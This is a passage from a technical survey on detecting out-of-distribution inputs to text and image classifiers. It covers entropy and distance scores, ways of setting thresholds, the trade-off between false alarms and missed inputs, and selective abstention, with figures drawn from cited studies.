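In this method, a language model writes descriptions of imaginary patients for each diagnosis. Software compares these with the real description and shifts probability towards the diagnoses whose imaginary patients are most similar, applying a stricter standard of similarity each round. With all four language models tested, the resulting probabilities for the OOD complaints had an entropy of about 2.5 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58. Probabilities taken directly from the models' logits had entropies from 1.0 to 2.1 bits.

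High entropy on OOD texts isn't enough to detect them if ordinary texts have high entropy too, as with the Bayesian adapters for RoBERTa. A method that gave every patient equal probabilities for all six diagnoses would reach 2.58 bits on OOD complaints, but its AUROC would be 50% because its entropy would be the same on ordinary complaints. The table therefore gives the average entropy, in bits, for both OOD and ordinary complaints.

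| Language model | Logits, ordinary complaints | Logits, OOD | Simulated patients, ordinary complaints | Simulated patients, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Med42 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

Both methods gave OOD complaints higher average entropy, but the gap was much larger with simulated patients. A useful threshold also depends on the model's entropy on ordinary complaints. For AlpaCare, a medical model that Sharma and colleagues left out of the OOD test, entropy computed from logits averaged 1.63 bits on ordinary complaints, higher than for any of the three models in the table on OOD complaints. A threshold that worked for Mistral would have flagged most of AlpaCare's ordinary patients.

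The entropies of individual ordinary and OOD texts can still overlap when their averages differ. With simulated patients, only 1.4% of AlpaCare's ordinary complaints had an entropy of 1.5 bits or more, which suggests that the overlap could be small. The method's AUROC of 92.3% doesn't show how large the overlap is, because it measures how well entropy identifies wrong diagnoses, not OOD texts, on a different dataset.

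For this set, a complaint that closely resembles a known diagnosis would be a harder test than migraine. On another of their datasets, which covers three mouth conditions, the method made 12 errors. In all of them it confused oral cancer with a harmless cyst, and it gave the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 89%. An unlisted condition with similar symptoms could get entropy just as low.

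## Setting a threshold and handling what it flags

AUROC measures how well a score ranks texts, but a working detector has to accept or flag each one, which requires choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC partly because it avoids that choice, and they noted that it isn't ideal when one group is much more common than the other. Engineers often have to set the threshold before they have seen any OOD texts, and those texts may be rare.

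### A threshold from in-distribution texts

The usual procedure needs only ID texts. The engineer computes the predictive entropy of ID texts held out of training and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. The system then flags every text with higher entropy, which should include about 5% of future ID texts. The engineer has to recalculate the threshold after retraining the classifier or when the ID texts change. For example, a newspaper that starts covering more football finance will get more flags on articles that fit both sport and business, even if none of the new articles are OOD.

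The 5% is only approximate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that such a guarantee holds on average over many possible held-out sets, whereas an engineer has only one. If the threshold is the $l$-th highest of $n$ independent held-out scores with no ties, the true false-alarm rate $u$ follows a Beta distribution:

$$u \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n+1-l).$$

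With 100 held-out texts and the fifth-highest score as the threshold, $u$ falls between about 2% and 9% in nine cases out of ten. With 1,000 texts and the 50th-highest score, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter way to set the threshold, which keeps the false-alarm rate under a target with a stated probability. To be 90% sure of staying under 5%, an engineer with 1,000 held-out texts would use the 41st-highest score, and one with only 100 would use the second-highest. The threshold from 100 texts flags about 2% of ID texts on average, so it misses more OOD texts.

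None of this limits how many OOD inputs the detector misses. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors accept between 32% and 91% of OOD images when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and the threshold accepts 95% of it. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that one detector with the same threshold missed 4% of the images in one OOD set, 11% in another and 51% in a third, which contained house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still 90%.

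They also tried setting the threshold with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training data than the images in the other OOD sets do. They chose the point where the two error rates were equal. Misses on house numbers fell to 17%, but false alarms rose from 5% to almost 20%. An engineer can do the same for text by holding a few classes out of training, as long as the final test uses different ones.

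### 100 foreign texts among 10,000

Suppose a system receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are OOD, and its threshold flags 5% of the ID texts. Under the equal-variance normal model used earlier, it also flags a share $\Phi(d-1.645)$ of the OOD texts, where $d$ is the gap between the two groups' means in standard deviations.

If the OOD texts are far from the training data ($d=2$), the system catches about 64 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID texts, so about one in nine of the 559 flagged texts is OOD. If the OOD texts are close to the training data ($d=0.5$), the system catches about 13 of them, or about one in 40 of the 508 flagged texts. A random sample of 508 texts would contain about five OOD texts.

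Lowering the threshold catches more, at a price:

| ID texts flagged | Far-OOD texts caught | Total flags | Near-OOD texts caught | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 136 | 3 | 102 |
| 5% | 64 | 559 | 13 | 508 |
| 10% | 76 | 1,066 | 22 | 1,012 |
| 20% | 88 | 2,068 | 37 | 2,017 |
| 50% | 98 | 5,048 | 69 | 5,019 |

Going from 5% to 10% catches nine more near-OOD texts and adds 495 false alarms. At two minutes per flag, that is about 17 hours of extra reading. The original threshold catches 64 far-OOD texts, and to catch as many near-OOD texts, the system would have to flag about 4,400 texts. Baran and colleagues describe systems with human review as a trade-off between accuracy and automation, and flagging that many texts would leave little of the work automated.

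The results also depend on how common OOD texts are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 texts were near-OOD, the original threshold would catch 126 of them alongside 450 false alarms, so 22% of flagged texts would be near-OOD instead of 2.5%. AUROC would be 64% in both cases.

Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flags, when each flag leads to costly follow-up such as contacting a bank customer. Suppose a team wants at least half of its flags to be genuine. For the far texts in the original example, a threshold that catches 18 of them and raises 18 false alarms would meet this target. For the near texts, the threshold would have to be more than nine standard deviations above the ID mean, where the model predicts practically no texts of either kind, so it would catch almost nothing.

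### Foreign inputs and likely mistakes

The example counts a flag as correct if the text is OOD. A team that mainly wants to avoid wrong labels would instead count a flag as correct if the model's label is wrong, and a different score may then work best.

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested the two aims on the same networks. They trained image classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as OOD data. The possible diagnoses stayed the same, so this was a change of background. For each score, they measured one AUROC for separating OOD from ID images and another for separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

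| Images and network | OOD, entropy | OOD, Mahalanobis | Mistakes, entropy | Mistakes, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.5% | 76.9% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 52.8% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 55.8% | 77.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% |
| Breast, VGG16 | 51.4% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 52.2% |

Entropy was close to chance at finding rulers and annotations but better than the Mahalanobis distance at finding mistakes, though only slightly in the first row. The researchers then used each kind of score as a filter, with thresholds set on held-out ID images. Filtering by MSP made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but barely reduced the share of OOD images. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the OOD images but sometimes made the remaining diagnoses less accurate. Using both filters gave the most trustworthy results but discarded the most images.

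They also edited the ruler or annotation out of all 478 OOD images and ran the classifiers again. Some diagnoses had been correct only because of the artefact, and these made up a larger share of the OOD predictions that passed the MSP filter. Such a classifier looks reliable until rulers stop coinciding with the right diagnosis, so it can depend on foreign features even when the filter has been good at catching its mistakes.

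The need for two scores also follows from theory. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that should reject both kinds of text. In simplified form, it rejects a text $x$ if

$$a\left(1-\max_k p(k \mid x)\right) + b\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} > c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the cost of each error. The first term is the chance that the top label is wrong for an ID text. The second measures how much more likely the text is under the OOD distribution than under the ID one. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches the same weighted sum from three different statements of the goal. Nobody knows $p_{\text{OOD}}$ before deployment, so in practice a feature-based score has to stand in for the second term.

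Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that MSP alone can fail badly on unseen classes. Suppose one article is 90% likely to belong to an unseen health section, 9% to sport and 1% to business. Another is 90% likely to belong to sport and 10% to business. A perfect classifier of the known classes gives both articles 90% for sport and 10% for business, so they have the same MSP.

An engineer with a limited budget may still have to choose one aim. In Hofman and colleagues' image benchmark, a single network was worse than an ensemble at detecting far-OOD images but still highly competitive at abstaining on likely mistakes. Paying for an ensemble may therefore bring little benefit if the aim is only to avoid errors on familiar inputs.

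### Abstaining when the domain changes

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested how well an OOD detector helps a system avoid mistakes. They trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a set of questions drawn half from the same source as the training data and half from another dataset. Each method they compared ranked the questions by confidence, and they recorded how many the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

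| Ranking method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| OOD detector | 37.9% |
| MSP | 48.2% |
| Average of 30 dropout passes | 57.5% |
| Trained error predictor | 56.1% |
| Error predictor with dropout features | 60.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The OOD detector did worst because BERT answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five foreign datasets, and the detector couldn't separate these from the ones BERT got wrong. MSP, by contrast, accepted too many foreign questions when one threshold was used for both kinds. At a top probability of 60%, about 80% of answers to familiar questions were right, compared with 45% for foreign ones.

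The error predictor is a small classifier that uses BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer to estimate whether BERT's answer is right. Kamath and colleagues trained it on familiar questions plus questions from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test. A team with any second source of labelled text could do the same. But neither the error predictor nor MSP was much use at recognising questions with no answer in the passage, which closely resemble ordinary questions, just as an unseen class can be close to the known ones in classification. At best, 54.0% of responses were right, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

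Later studies mostly found the same difficulty. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained multilingual BERT to separate simple sentences from complex ones. On familiar sources, abstaining on the 10% most uncertain texts raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. The gains were smaller on new sources and languages, where distance scores became erratic and sometimes lowered F1. Averaging dropout passes still worked comparatively well there, as it had for Kamath and colleagues.

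*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling brings confidence closer to accuracy but does not improve the choice of which inputs to reject. In its tests on synthetic data and cancer images, rejection fell further short of the ideal as the inputs differed more from the training data.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, adapt distance scores to find a classifier's mistakes. They split the training examples into those the classifier labels correctly and those it labels wrongly, then compare a new input's distance to each group. Combining this comparison with a score from the logits worked better than earlier methods under domain shift, on both images and text. The method needs enough wrongly labelled training examples, and a fine-tuned classifier may have very few.

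### Finding what the detector misses

Many teams would monitor a detector by watching the share of texts it flags. In the example above, 10,000 ID texts would produce 500 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The 100 far-OOD texts raise the total to 559, which stands out. The 100 near-OOD texts raise it to 508, which nobody would notice. Other signs are more useful:

| Sign of missed near-OOD texts | Check |
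|---|---|
| Confident errors cluster in one predicted class | Label a random sample of accepted texts from that class |
| A new topic appears, but its texts have normal entropy | Group recent texts by vocabulary or features and compare each group with held-out ID texts |
| Users report wrong labels that reviewers never saw | Score the reported texts and count how many fall below the threshold |
| The classifier is confident about a class left out of training | Apply the planned threshold to that class before deployment and record the share missed |

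The most dependable check is to label a random sample of the accepted texts, because nobody has to guess what the new texts look like. In the near-OOD example, the system accepts 9,492 texts, including 87 OOD ones. A sample of 300 has a 94% chance of containing at least one OOD text. If the sample contains none, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted texts are OOD, but that could still mean more than 90 misses.

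The sample also gives an estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers label 5% of the accepted texts and find four OOD ones, the system has missed about 80. It also flagged 13, so it catches an estimated 14%. With only four examples, the true number of misses could be from about 20 to 200, so the team should keep adding to the sample. If most of the errors are in sport, reviewers will find more of them faster by sampling only texts labelled sport.

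Yamada and colleagues automate this process. People label every flagged input and a random fifth of the accepted ones. The system uses these labels to estimate its miss rate, and sets the threshold so that this estimate plus a safety margin stays below 5%. It also trains a new score on the OOD inputs found so far. At first it sends everything to people, because it has too few OOD examples to justify accepting anything.

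In their image experiments, they changed the kind of OOD input after 50,000 images. When the change was from far-OOD to near-OOD images, the system exceeded the 5% limit until it had adapted, but the reverse change caused no violation. A threshold's success on distant inputs is therefore no evidence that it will catch closer ones. Keeping misses that low can also cause many false alarms. In the near-OOD example, catching 95 of the 100 texts without improving the score would also flag 87% of the ID texts.

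Once reviewers have labelled enough missed articles from a new health section, developers can also use them to add a health class to the classifier, which makes those articles ID. They then have to compute a new threshold, because adding a class changes the entropy of the other texts too.
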